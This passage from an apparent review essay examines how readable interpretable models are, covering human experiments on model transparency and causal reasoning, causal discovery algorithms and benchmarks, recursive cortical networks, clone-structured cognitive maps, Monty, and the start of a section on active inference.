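A reader who knows what a model's variables mean still has to work out what the model will do with them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, using a linear model of New York apartment prices. In the main comparison, everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices. The model had either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people saw either its weights or a black box.

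In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the weights of the two-input model were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind even people who saw no weights. The negative weight on the total number of rooms may have confused them. It corrected for the overlap with bedrooms, and was as easy to misread as the vaccination weight in Lipton's flu example.

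Being able to predict the model didn't make people better at using it. On ordinary apartments, people with the transparent two-input model followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box, although both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. The researchers also made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra ones added $700,000 and made its prediction far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

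Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms, and the disadvantage of transparency essentially disappeared for them. It was also absent in the third experiment, where people estimated every price before seeing the model. So the weights seem to do harm mainly when people see them before thinking about the case.

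In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), 1,000 people worked through models by hand. Their accuracy fell as the number of operations rose, both when they calculated a model's answer and when they had to say how a small change to the input would affect it.

These were all predictive models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) extends the approach to generative models by asking people to adjust latent variables until the model's output matches a target. The task tests simulatability but not grounding.

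### Three variables and two arrows

Psychologists have often tested people on networks with two causes and one effect, like the lawn model in the first section, and many people get explaining away wrong. In *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?*, Rottman and Hastie (2015) gave 51 students a diagram in which two bodily quantities, such as the absorption of water and of fructose, each raised a third, and told them to assume that nothing else mattered. The students then saw 32 cases one at a time, which together contained all the information they needed, and earned 8 cents for each correct answer.

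The effect was high in 14 of the 32 cases, and the first cause was high in 10 of those 14, so the correct probability of the first cause given the effect is 0.71. The students' average answers were quite different from the correct ones:

| What the students knew | Correct probability of the first cause | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Effect high, second cause high | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Effect high, second cause unknown | 0.71 | 0.59 |
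| Effect high, second cause low | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The last row is like finding the grass wet with the sprinkler off. The effect never occurred without at least one of the causes, so the first cause was certain, but the students gave it a probability of only 0.69.

They also used irrelevant information when reasoning about chains such as rain → wet grass → wet shoes. Once someone knows that the grass is wet, learning that it rained doesn't help them predict whether the shoes are wet. This is an example of the Markov condition, which lets a reader of a causal graph ignore distant variables when the ones in between are known. In the students' chain, the correct answer was 0.75 regardless of the distant variable, but they gave 0.78 when it was high and 0.59 when it was low. Across all the networks, 44 of the 51 students tended to make this mistake. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*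 notes that people make it however they learn about the network.

People do better in some conditions. When Rottman and Hastie replaced "high" and "low" with numbers from 0 to 100, a second group of students did explain away, but on average by no more than about half the correct amount. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) also describes the usual finding as too little explaining away rather than none. *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025) attributes errors of this kind to limited mental resources, using a model of reasoning that gives correct answers when those resources are sufficient.

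Another possibility is that people are sensibly allowing for causes that the diagram leaves out. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 language models with 48 students on a network with two causes and one effect. The study gave no probabilities, so there were no exact right answers. The students explained away only weakly and seemed to leave room for unmentioned causes, while most of the language models explained away strongly and treated the stated causes as nearly the only ones. This defence is weaker for the students Rottman and Hastie tested, who were told to ignore other causes and had seen the data.

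Language models have improved quickly at this task. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) found at least some explaining away in GPT-4o and Claude 3, but none in GPT-3.5 or Gemini Pro. By the end of that year, *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) had found it in 27 of 30 language models. Dettki and colleagues also replaced the variable names with random strings. Some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the stated causal rules almost perfectly with either set of names. A language model could therefore do some of this reasoning for a human reader, but it might rely on an incomplete graph more than the reader would.

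### From three variables to thousands

None of these experiments used a model with thousands of connected variables. People who are bad at mental arithmetic could still use one if a computer can do the inference, just as anyone with the lawn program can use it to compute the probability of rain. But to notice when a program is wrong, they need some idea of the right answer. Students who gave a probability of 0.69 to a cause that was certain would have had little reason to doubt a faulty program that returned 0.7.

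Large graphs are supposed to stay manageable because each variable connects directly to only a few others, which lets a reader work on one small part at a time. The students' mistakes with chains suggest that readers may struggle to do this, since the students couldn't ignore an irrelevant variable even in a chain of three. Software could help by hiding the variables that don't matter to a given question.

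The participants were also mostly students and online workers with little time. Experts with more time can learn more from a transparent model. For example, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read their model's weights, saw that it would overvalue bathrooms, and designed their misleading apartments accordingly. But they had at most eight weights to read. A CTM with 1,000 topics has 499,500 correlations between pairs of topics, and checking them at a minute each would take one person about four working years.

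Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to warn people about unusual cases. In a world model with thousands of variables, nearly every case is unusual in some respect, so the second model would have to pick out the oddities that matter. People would then depend on a model they hadn't read.

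## Do causal graphs learned from data show what causes what?

In the explaining-away experiments, the researchers told people which way the arrows ran. An algorithm that learns a graph must infer the arrows from data, such as a table with a row for each morning and columns for rain, sprinkler and grass. Researchers call this causal discovery when the arrows are meant to represent causes.

Trying every graph is practical only for tables with very few variables. Three variables allow 25 graphs without loops, but ten allow 4,175,098,976,430,598,143. At a billion graphs a second, checking them all would take about 132 years, so algorithms need shortcuts.

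### Learning arrows from independence

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, uses tests of independence. Two variables are independent if knowing one doesn't help anyone predict the other. Suppose the lawn table has an extra column for the wet shoes of whoever crosses the grass, and that dew sometimes wets the grass and wind sometimes dries it. PC then works like this:

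1. Link every pair of variables, without arrowheads. Four variables have six links.
2. Remove the link between any two variables that are independent. Rain and the sprinkler lose theirs.
3. Test the remaining pairs again while holding one neighbouring variable fixed, then two, and so on. If we already know whether the grass is wet, neither rain nor the sprinkler helps us predict the shoes, so both lose their links to shoes. Only the three links to grass remain.
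4. Find pairs that share a neighbour but have no link to each other. If they became independent without holding that neighbour fixed, both links point into it. This gives rain → grass ← sprinkler.
5. Orient any other link that has only one possible direction. An arrow from shoes to grass would make rain and shoes independent even when the grass isn't held fixed, and they aren't. The arrow must therefore run from grass to shoes.

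PC finds every arrow here because the grass has two independent causes. Without the sprinkler column, it couldn't orient any of them. With rain as X, grass as Y and shoes as Z, the chain X→Y→Z has the joint distribution p(x) p(y|x) p(z|y). By Bayes' rule, p(x) p(y|x) equals p(y) p(x|y), so the distribution also equals p(y) p(x|y) p(z|y), which describes X←Y→Z. Applying the rule again gives p(z) p(y|z) p(x|y), which describes X←Y←Z. The three graphs fit any table equally well, but they predict different effects from wetting the grass with a hose.

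| Graph | X and Z | X and Z when Y is fixed | What changes if someone sets Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| X→Y→Z | dependent | independent | Z |
| X←Y←Z | dependent | independent | X |
| X←Y→Z | dependent | independent | X and Z |
| X→Y←Z | independent | dependent | neither |

Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. The 25 three-variable graphs fall into 11 classes. PC leaves a link without an arrowhead when the link's direction differs among graphs in the same class, so it couldn't rule out from these three columns alone that wet shoes cause rain.

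### What the algorithm takes for granted

Even with unlimited data, PC can go wrong unless the variables satisfy an assumption called faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the shape of the graph and not from a coincidence in the numbers. The original lawn model breaks this assumption because the grass is wet exactly when it rained or the sprinkler ran. Once rain and sprinkler are fixed, the grass can't vary, so PC would conclude that grass and shoes are independent given those two and delete a true link. Effects can also cancel out, as when a gardener waters just enough on dry nights to make up for the missing rain. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) notes that faithfulness can't be tested.

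PC also assumes that there are no hidden common causes. If a table has columns for wet grass and wet pavement but none for rain, PC will link the two, although neither wets the other. An algorithm called FCI drops this assumption and uses more kinds of mark. For the four-column lawn table it returns

rain o→ grass ←o sprinkler, and grass → shoes

The arrowheads at grass mean that wet grass causes neither rain nor the sprinkler. The circle at rain means that rain may cause wet grass, or that something outside the table may cause both. The plain arrow means that wet grass causes wet shoes. FCI can also return a double-headed arrow, which means that neither variable causes the other and a hidden variable causes both. For the table with only grass and pavement, FCI would put a circle at each end of the link, which is correct but gives the reader almost no information about what causes what.

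### Scores and smooth optimisation

Other algorithms give each graph a score and search for the graph with the highest one. A common score is the logarithm of the probability the fitted graph gives to the data, minus (k/2) log n, where k is the number of parameters and n is the number of rows. With 1,000 rows, an extra parameter improves the score only if it raises the log-probability by more than about 3.5. Greedy equivalence search adds links until the score stops improving, then removes links until it stops improving again. Scores of this kind usually rate all the graphs in an equivalence class the same, so they can't determine the direction of links that PC leaves undirected.

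Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, turned the search into a smooth optimisation problem. Their method, NOTEARS, gives every possible arrow a weight and predicts each variable as a weighted sum of the others. It adjusts all the weights together to reduce the squared errors, subject to a condition that rules out loops:

trace(exp(W ∘ W)) − d = 0

W is the matrix of weights, W ∘ W is W with every weight squared, and d is the number of variables. The exponential is a sum of powers of W ∘ W, and the diagonal of the kth power adds up the strengths of all loops of length k. For two variables with weight a from A to B and weight b from B to A, the left side is 2 cosh(ab) − 2. This equals 1.09 if both weights are 1, 0.26 if one is 1 and the other is 0.5, and 0 if either is 0.

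NOTEARS came very close to the true graphs on simulated data, and Reisach and colleagues found that the way such data are generated helps explain this. In a typical simulation, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus some noise, so variance builds up along the arrows. If A has variance 1, each weight is 1.5 and each new noise term has variance 1, then in the chain A→B→C, B has variance 3.25 and C has variance 8.31. Sorting the three variables from lowest to highest variance would put them in causal order.

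Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately simple algorithm, sortnregress, to show how much can be learned from the order of the variances. It sorts the variables by variance, predicts each one from those before it, and keeps the useful predictors as causes. On simulated graphs of 10 to 50 variables, it matched NOTEARS. When they rescaled every column to the same variance, NOTEARS could no longer recover the true graph or even its equivalence class. In real data, variance may not reliably rise from cause to effect. In a well-known dataset on signalling proteins, it rose along 57% of the causal paths, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Because NOTEARS depends on scale, recording a cause in grams instead of kilograms can also reverse an arrow in the learned graph.

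Some assumptions allow an algorithm to orient every arrow. For example, enough data will determine the whole graph if all effects are linear, the noise doesn't follow a bell curve, and there are no hidden common causes.

### Results on real systems

Interventions should help determine the arrows that observations alone can't. Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2022) tested this in *CausalBench* on two sets of about 162,700 human cells each. Biologists had turned down one gene per cell, covering 622 genes in one set and 383 in the other. Because nobody knows the true graph of which genes regulate which, the researchers compared the learned graphs with databases of known interactions. They also checked in held-out cells whether turning down one gene changed the activity of the genes its arrows pointed to.

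Methods that used the interventions did no better than methods that ignored them. The top-ranked method on one dataset was GRNBoost, which looks for genes whose activity helps predict that of another gene and doesn't use causal theory. On the other dataset, it was sortnregress, which Reisach and colleagues had written as a diagnostic tool. Most of the causal methods couldn't handle all the genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues ran them on subsets. Leaving genes out can create hidden common causes. The check on held-out cells also counts indirect effects as correct, so it can't show whether a method has found the direct ones.

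*The CausalBench Challenge* (Chevalley et al., 2025) reports that the winners of a later contest on the same benchmark did significantly better than the earlier methods. One of the strongest methods, Mean Difference, only measures how much a gene's average activity changes when another gene is turned down. *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026) tested six methods, including Mean Difference. On simulated networks of ten genes, the two best causal methods scored 0.92 and 0.90 out of 1. On real melanoma cells with 221 genes, even the two most similar learned graphs shared only 4.8% of the arrows that appeared in either, so two graphs with 100 arrows each would have about nine in common. Mean Difference matched the observed effects best, but it can't separate direct effects from indirect ones, and separating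 them is the main reason for wanting a causal graph.

Researchers know the true causal graph for rivers because water flows downstream. *CausalRivers* (Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues, 2025) contains five years of flow measurements from 666 stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria. The full graphs were too large for the algorithms, so most tests used three to five stations. On random groups of five, the best method scored 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing. This simple linear method checks whether one station's past helps predict another's future. A rule based on human knowledge that smaller rivers flow into bigger ones scored 0.75, ahead of a version of PC for time series at 0.65.

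The newest methods are neural networks that train on many simulated tables with known graphs, and then produce a graph for a new table within seconds. *FoundCause* (2026) presents one that allows for hidden common causes. *CDFM* (2026) presents another and reports strong results on measurements from a real optical device. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, compared 18 methods, including these two, on 1,200 simulated systems and 13 real datasets. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the true arrows and adds few false ones:

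| Method | Simulated, random graphs | Simulated, realistic processes | Simulated, scientific formulas | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

No method scored higher than CDFM's 0.39 on the real data without interventions. A method with that score might get about three in five of its arrows wrong. Some of those apparent errors could be mistakes in the published graphs, which nobody has independently verified. On the simulated systems, NOTEARS had no better F1 than a control that put the variables in random order, though it made fewer mistakes overall because it drew fewer arrows. More data wouldn't have helped much. On simulated systems of 30 variables, FoundCause improved only from 0.64 to 0.66 when the number of rows rose from 1,000 to 10,000.

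### Reading a learned graph

The nodes of a learned graph are easy to read because they are supplied variables, named after the table's columns. A graph that people build usually contains more than names and arrows. For example, one of Li and colleagues' simulated systems describes how wildfire smoke gets into a home, using 20 variables and 26 arrows. Each arrow comes with a written reason, and the true level of smoke indoors and the reading on a cheap sensor are separate variables. A perfect learning algorithm would recover the 26 arrows but not the reasons. If the table included only the sensor reading, a reader could easily mistake it for the true smoke level.

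How well a reader can find out why an arrow is present or missing depends on the algorithm. With PC, a reader can find the reason for each missing link, such as that rain and shoes were independent with grass fixed. With FoundCause or CDFM, the reason for an arrow is in the weights of a neural network, so people can read the graph but can't see how the method arrived at it.

How easily people can follow a graph depends more on its density than on its size. Researchers usually test on small networks. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) lists a lung disease network with 8 variables and an intensive care network with 37 variables and 46 arrows. The graph for eastern Germany's rivers has 666 stations but only 651 arrows, and anyone who can read a map can follow it. But 622 genes allow 386,262 possible arrows. If 1% of them exist, the graph has nearly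 3,900 arrows, or about six leaving each gene. A biologist could still look up one gene's direct effects, but about 1,300 four-step paths would lead out of that gene. People who misjudge networks of three variables are unlikely to add up the effects along all of those paths.

A wrong arrow looks the same as a right one. Anyone would question an arrow from wet shoes to rain, but few people could spot a mistaken arrow between two genes, and biologists want the graph because they don't already know which genes affect which. They could keep only the arrows that several algorithms agree on, though this would have left few arrows in the melanoma data. They could also test an arrow directly, since it implies that turning down one gene will change another. This is an advantage over a weight in a neural network, which usually implies nothing that anyone could check in a laboratory. But the second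 gene would also change if the effect were indirect, so the experiment wouldn't confirm that the arrow is in the right place.

### Starting from pixels

All these methods need a table whose columns are meaningful variables. A camera supplies only pixels, and a graph of which pixels cause which would be useless. Causal representation learning tries to find the variables and the causal graph together, from images alone. It assumes that a few latent variables z, connected by the graph, produce each image x through a mixing function, x = g(z).

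Images alone aren't enough to identify the latent variables, so the identifiability theorems require extra information. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reviews many of the options. A theorem by Buchholz and colleagues requires a separate set of images, called an environment, for an intervention on each latent variable, though the sets don't need labels for which variable changed. It also assumes that the latent variables affect one another linearly, with bell-curve noise. Other theorems use pairs of observations from before and after an intervention, video with a record of which variable someone changed at each step, or several sensors that respond to some of the same variables.

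Interventions help because a learner can prefer variables for which each intervention changes only one mechanism. Suppose a faulty valve makes the sprinkler run more often for a few weeks. If the learner has separate variables for rain and sprinkler, only the sprinkler's behaviour changes in those weeks, but if it has two blends of rain and sprinkler, both blends change.

If each intervention changes a single latent variable, the number of environments must grow in proportion to the number of variables, so a model with thousands of latent variables would need thousands of environments. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) says that intervening on several variables at once could in principle reduce this number. Even when a theorem applies, it typically does not determine the variables' order or scale, and it never provides their names.

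In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three methods on a box containing a coloured light, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. The five variables to find were the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. One of these methods, by Buchholz and colleagues, received 60,000 images, including a set from an intervention on each variable. On images from a noise-free simulator, the learned variables had an average correlation of 0.89 with the true ones. On real photographs the average was 0.29, and the method produced very different graphs each time it ran. Gamella and colleagues attributed this to noise in the real images, which the method doesn't account for.

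The second method, which combines several sensors, recovered the colours but not the filter angles, even though one of its sensors measured an angle almost perfectly. The third method, which learns from sequences with recorded interventions, failed on both the real and the simulated images. The photographs contained the necessary information, since an ordinary neural network could recover all five variables when it trained on their true values. Gamella and colleagues couldn't rule out that the second and third methods would have worked with other network designs.

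A newer method, described in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026), did recover a small graph exactly. Given 10,000 simulated black-and-white images of balls and a seesaw, each reduced to 256 pixels, it found four yes-or-no variables and the correct arrows between them. To work out what each variable meant, the researchers switched it on and looked at which pixels became brighter. This is practical with four variables that each affect a different part of the picture.

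## What do recursive cortical networks and similar brain-inspired models expose?

Methods that look for causal variables in images assume little about what those variables are, which is one reason they need so much extra information. By contrast, the designers of the recursive cortical network (RCN), at the AI company Vicarious, studied the visual cortex and decided in advance what kinds of variable the model could contain.

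An RCN is a generative model of images that people can draw as a factor graph. George, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2025), in *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference*, describe its parts:

- **Features** are yes-or-no variables. At the bottom, a feature means that there is an edge with a certain slant at a certain place. Higher up it might mean a corner, and at the top a whole letter or object.
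- **Pools** are variables whose values are slightly different versions of a feature, such as the same edge moved by a pixel. They let the model recognise an A whose strokes have shifted.
- **Lateral factors** link neighbouring pools and favour choices that make a continuous contour. Without them, each piece of a stroke could shift on its own and the letter would fall apart.
- **The surface model** is a grid of variables for the colour and texture of each patch. Neighbouring patches tend to match unless a contour runs between them.

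The separate surface model has a parallel in human vision. George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020) point out in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* that people recognise a rainbow-coloured banana or a chair made of ice the first time they see one.

The lowest-level features have exact definitions. *Recursive Cortical Network*, by ayaz-amin, explains how Vicarious's public code learns a shape from one training image. Sixteen filters each detect edges with one slant. The code keeps an edge, deletes any others within three pixels, and repeats this across the image. It then links the remaining edges, starting with the closest pairs. It stores a list of entries such as (4, 20, 31), which means an edge with slant number 4 at row 20, column 31.

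### How "m" gives way to "un"

When someone writes "un" with the letters touching, the right-hand stroke of the u and the two strokes of the n look a lot like an m. In the 2020 paper, George and colleagues use this example to show why a vision model needs to consider the whole image.

Some invented scores show how it works. A reading gains 4 points if it accounts for the left side of the u, 3 for the u's right-hand stroke, and 6 for the n. It loses 2 points for each letter it includes, because any given letter is unlikely to be at any given place. A reading that includes the m loses 1 more point, because the m also needs an arch between the u and the n, where there is little ink.

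| Letters switched on | Score |
|---|---|
| m | 3 + 6 − 1 − 2 = 6 |
| u | 4 + 3 − 2 = 5 |
| n | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| m and u | 4 + 3 + 6 − 1 − 4 = 8 |
| u and n | 4 + 3 + 6 − 4 = 9 |

Inference starts with a fast forward pass, in which messages travel from the edges up to the letters. Short-range lateral messages check that nearby edges fit together. Each letter gets full credit for every stroke it could account for, even strokes that another letter could also account for, so the m scores highest, with 6.

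The backward pass starts from the strongest candidates and sends messages down about which edges each one predicts. The network uses longer-range lateral messages to check that those edges form continuous contours. A stroke is present if any letter containing it is present, which is the same OR rule that linked the grass to rain and the sprinkler, so letters that share a stroke are competing explanations for it. Once the u and the n are on, they account for every stroke, and adding the m would lower the total by 3, so the network switches the m off.

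The result includes a "backtrace", which shows the edges that belong to each object in the network's final interpretation. Lavin, Guntupalli and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Visual Cortex Phenomena using Recursive Cortical Network*, tested an RCN on pictures in which people see the outline of a shape that isn't there, such as a triangle in the blank space between three partial discs. The network filled in the missing outline, and the backtrace distinguished these edges from those with evidence in the picture. In another test, part of a square was either missing or hidden behind something. The square scored higher when something covered the gap, because a missing edge counts against the square while a hidden one counts neither for nor against it. A reader who disagrees with the network's answer can therefore see whether it left out an edge, filled one in or treated one as hidden.

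People can check an RCN's interpretation far more easily than they can predict it or follow how the network reached it. Suppose a letter has 100 lateral links and each pool allows 25 positions. A message along a lateral link then contains 25 numbers, and ten rounds of messages in both directions produce 50,000 numbers for one letter at one place. The graph also contains loops, so the messages are not guaranteed to settle on the best interpretation. When two interpretations score about the same, a slight change in the messages can switch the network from one to the other.

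### From CAPTCHAs to cortical columns

The recursive cortical network (RCN) became known for breaking CAPTCHAs. Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) reports that one model solved 66.6% of reCAPTCHAs, 64.4% of BotDetect's, 57.4% of Yahoo's and 57.1% of PayPal's. A 1% success rate was then enough to make a CAPTCHA ineffective. Models tuned to a single style reached up to 90%. On a benchmark of text in photographs, RCN was 300 times more data-efficient than models without its built-in structure. It also still worked when the letters in a CAPTCHA were spaced further apart, whereas a convolutional neural network, then the standard model for images, did badly after small changes in spacing.

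Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic later acquired Vicarious's business, and some of RCN's designers moved to Google DeepMind. The designers' later work on RCN has been mainly about the brain. The cortex contains vertical clusters of connected neurons called columns, and neuroscientists disagree about what they do. *Cortical Microcircuits from a Generative Vision Model* (George, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) proposed that each column represents one yes-or-no variable, such as "there is a line with this slant here" or "this is the letter B".

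In the 2025 theory by George and colleagues, neurons in layer 4 of a cortical column add up the evidence from below, and those in layers 2 and 3 handle lateral links and pooling. Layer 5 combines this with information from above to produce the column's overall belief, and layer 6 sends predictions back down. The thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, does the explaining away. Many predictive-coding theories instead represent beliefs as bell curves over continuous variables, which can't represent two rival interpretations at once.

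The theory fits much of the known anatomy. It also explains why neurons respond to illusory contours later than to real ones, since illusory contours depend on messages from higher levels. But several circuits could carry out the same calculations, and George and colleagues call theirs a starting point. If they are right, a neuroscientist could read the state of a column as a yes or no, but would still have to find out what that yes or no refers to.

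### Where the meanings come from

RCN's designers supplied its edge filters, layers, pooling and lateral connections, and its separation of contours from surfaces. Readers therefore know what the lowest variables mean and where to look for shape or colour. This illustrates xuan's argument that designers can put meaning into the building blocks of a learned model.

The built-in structure can also be wrong for the task. According to ayaz-amin, a network with tight pools may not recognise a chair that differs from the one in its training image, while a network with loose pools makes false matches. The network also needs clean training images. In their 2020 paper, George and colleagues acknowledged that learning complex graphical models was still difficult, and suggested that it might require many more built-in assumptions than machine-learning researchers were used to making.

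Each top-level variable in RCN is labeled with the letter it is supposed to detect. These labels come from the training data, and anyone can test them by showing RCN some letters. But a neural network trained on the same letters would have the same labels on its outputs, so RCN has no advantage here.

The intermediate features are learned variables, and a reader can trace each one down to its edges and draw it. In a three-level network for a square, the middle features are corners, each made of four short line segments. A part shared by K and R might have no English name, but people could still see what it was. This works because the parts of a shape are also shapes and are only a few steps from the pixels. A learned variable for something that isn't a shape, such as "about to fall over", would be harder to draw.

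### Maps made of clones

Several of RCN's designers also developed clone-structured cognitive graphs, which model how the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, could learn maps. These graphs are a type of hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes from step to step and each state produces an observation.

Different places can look the same. Suppose an agent experiences the sequences A→C→E and B→C→D. A model with one state for C doesn't record how the agent got there, so it also predicts A→C→D. A clone graph can have two states for C, one reached from A and the other from B. Designers usually give each observation a fixed number of these states, called clones, and the learning algorithm determines how they connect.

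In *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps*, George, Rikhye and colleagues (2021) simulated an agent taking 50,000 random steps through a room with 48 locations but only four colours. The agent received each action as a number, without being told which direction it meant. When the researchers drew the learned states and their connections, they got the layout of the room. The method also worked in a room of 6 by 8 locations that looked the same everywhere except near the walls, but in a similar room of 9 by 11, it confused some places in the middle.

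The model is given the colour variables and learns the clones. A reader can't distinguish clones of the same colour by their entries alone, but each clone's position in the drawing shows which place it represents. The drawing might be rotated or mirrored, so the reader needs a few landmarks to line it up with the room.

*Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs for End-to-End Cognitive Map Learning from Image Sequences* (Nikzad, Sarbishegi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the colours with images of handwritten digits. Each place had a digit, and the agent saw a new image of it on each visit. A neural network learned to sort the images into a few categories. The largest environment had 87 places, and its model had 151 states. Each state nearly always corresponded to one place, since the agent was at the place most strongly associated with its current state 98% of the time.

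With four possible actions, the model's 151 states have 91,204 transition probabilities. When Nikzad and colleagues drew every connection with a probability above 1%, the map included all the true connections, but only 16% of those it showed were real. They then kept only the connections that the agent appeared to use in more than 0.2% of its steps, which made the map essentially perfect. They describe the learned transitions as the map itself, unlike maps that researchers extract from a neural network afterwards. But a person needs the filtered version, and the model still contains the weak connections it leaves out.

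Other clone graphs have been similar in size. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) used one to map 105 locations with six tile colours. *Learning dynamic cognitive map with autonomous navigation* compared clone graphs with another method in environments of 7 to 23 rooms. Nikzad and colleagues note that their own environments never changed, and that a clone graph isn't designed to track moving objects.

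### Monty's mug

The Thousand Brains Project, a research group in California, builds on a different theory of the cortical column, in which each column learns models of whole objects through movement. Its first system, Monty, represents an object as a set of points, each with a three-dimensional location, a surface orientation, and features such as colour and curvature.

In *Thousand-Brains Systems*, Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) trained Monty on 77 simulated household objects, usually showing each in 14 orientations. Monty moved a small sensor over each object and added points as it went. During training it received the object's name and orientation, so "mug" is a supplied label, but the points came from its own observations.

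To recognise an object, Monty keeps many hypotheses, each with an object, an orientation, a location on the object and an evidence score. If the leading candidates are a mug and a soup can, Monty lines up the two models and finds the point on the mug that is furthest from any point on the can. That point is usually on the handle, so Monty moves the sensor there. A reader can draw both sets of points and see why it moved there.

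People can also predict some of Monty's behaviour from its rules. A mismatch in surface orientation counts against a hypothesis but a mismatch in colour doesn't, so Monty should recognise many objects even when their colour is wrong. It identified 98.6% of objects in familiar orientations, and 88.1% in new orientations with noisy sensors. When every surface also appeared bright blue, in addition to the new orientations and noise, it still identified 73.1%.

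Monty has no variable for "handle", so the handle a reader sees in a drawing of the mug is only a set of points that happen to form one. An RCN represents parts more explicitly than Monty does, but it is less explicit about positions in space. Their theories of the brain differ even more. In the RCN theory, a cortical column represents the answer to one yes-or-no question, while in Monty's it contains models of whole objects, so the two kinds of column would need very different methods of interpretation.

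*The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) calls Monty a "simple, first-generation implementation" and says that the same principles should work at any level of abstraction. The theory behind it extends to ideas such as mathematics and society. People can read Monty's model of a mug because its axes are the three dimensions of space. It is unclear what the axes of a model of society would be, or whether anyone could recognise something in a drawing of it.

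### Testing the readers

Claims that these models are easy to understand are based mostly on the models' design. In a magazine review of RCN, Spanier (2018) wrote that its internal logic can be "justified / understood", unlike that of most deep learning. Vicarious said that building in the right structure helps with interpretability. But the CAPTCHA results measure how well the network reads letters, not whether people can understand how it works.

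Leadholm and colleagues compared Monty's hypotheses with human categories. They chose ten objects and grouped them by how similar Monty's evidence for them was, which produced recognisable groups of cutlery, boxes and cups. This suggests that Monty's grouping of objects by similarity is close to ours, at least for those ten objects, but it doesn't show that people could find a mistake in one of its models.

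The scores from Nikzad and colleagues come closer to testing readability, since they measure how reliably each state corresponds to a place. But the researchers needed the true map to calculate them, and someone using a clone graph to explore an unfamiliar building would not have one.

None of these experiments gave people a model and asked them to predict its behaviour or find its errors, as researchers have done with topic models and models of apartment prices. Researchers could easily add a false connection to a clone graph and test whether people notice it. People would probably spot one that crossed the whole map but mistake one between neighbouring rooms for a door.

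## Are active-inference agents as transparent as their builders say?

An active-inference agent uses one generative model to perceive, learn and act, and some supporters of active inference claim that all three processes are transparent. The agent minimises a quantity called free energy when it perceives and learns, and a related quantity, expected free energy, when it chooses what to do.

### How the agent forms beliefs and chooses actions

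Write s for the hidden states of the world and o for an observation. The agent's belief, q, gives a probability to each possible state. The free energy of that belief is an average over the states, weighted by q:

F = average of [log q(s) − log p(o, s)]

F can't fall below −log p(o), which measures how surprising the observation is, and it reaches that value only when q is the exact posterior. Lowering F therefore brings the agent closer to the answer that Bayes' rule would give. In the lawn model, the joint probability of wet grass and rain is 0.20, and that of wet grass and no rain is 0.24. Three possible beliefs about rain then have these free energies:

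| Believed probability of rain | Free energy |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 0.90 | 1.27 |

The minimum is −log 0.44, or 0.82, and the belief that reaches it is the familiar 0.45.

Large models have too many combinations of states for an agent to calculate exact probabilities, so designers restrict the beliefs it can hold, usually by treating hidden variables as independent. This can distort the result. For example, wet grass means that it rained or the sprinkler ran. A belief that treats the two as independent can rule out that neither happened only by giving one of them a probability of 1. The best such belief gives the sprinkler a probability of 1 and rain 0.2, while the correct probabilities are 0.68 for the sprinkler and 0.45 for rain.

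To choose an action, the agent predicts what would happen under each of many plans and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy. Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference*, write this as

G = risk + ambiguity − epistemic value

Risk is the gap between the outcomes the agent predicts and those it prefers. Ambiguity is how unpredictable the observations would be even if the agent knew the state. Epistemic value is how much the agent expects to learn. Suppose the agent has two plans, neither of which involves any ambiguity. The first has a risk of 0.5 and would teach the agent nothing, so G is 0.5. The second has a risk of 0.7 but an epistemic value of 0.4, so G is 0.3. The agent picks the second plan because its G is lower. Someone who saw only the action might think it was a mistake, but the breakdown shows that the agent gave up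 some expected reward for information.

### The claim of direct access

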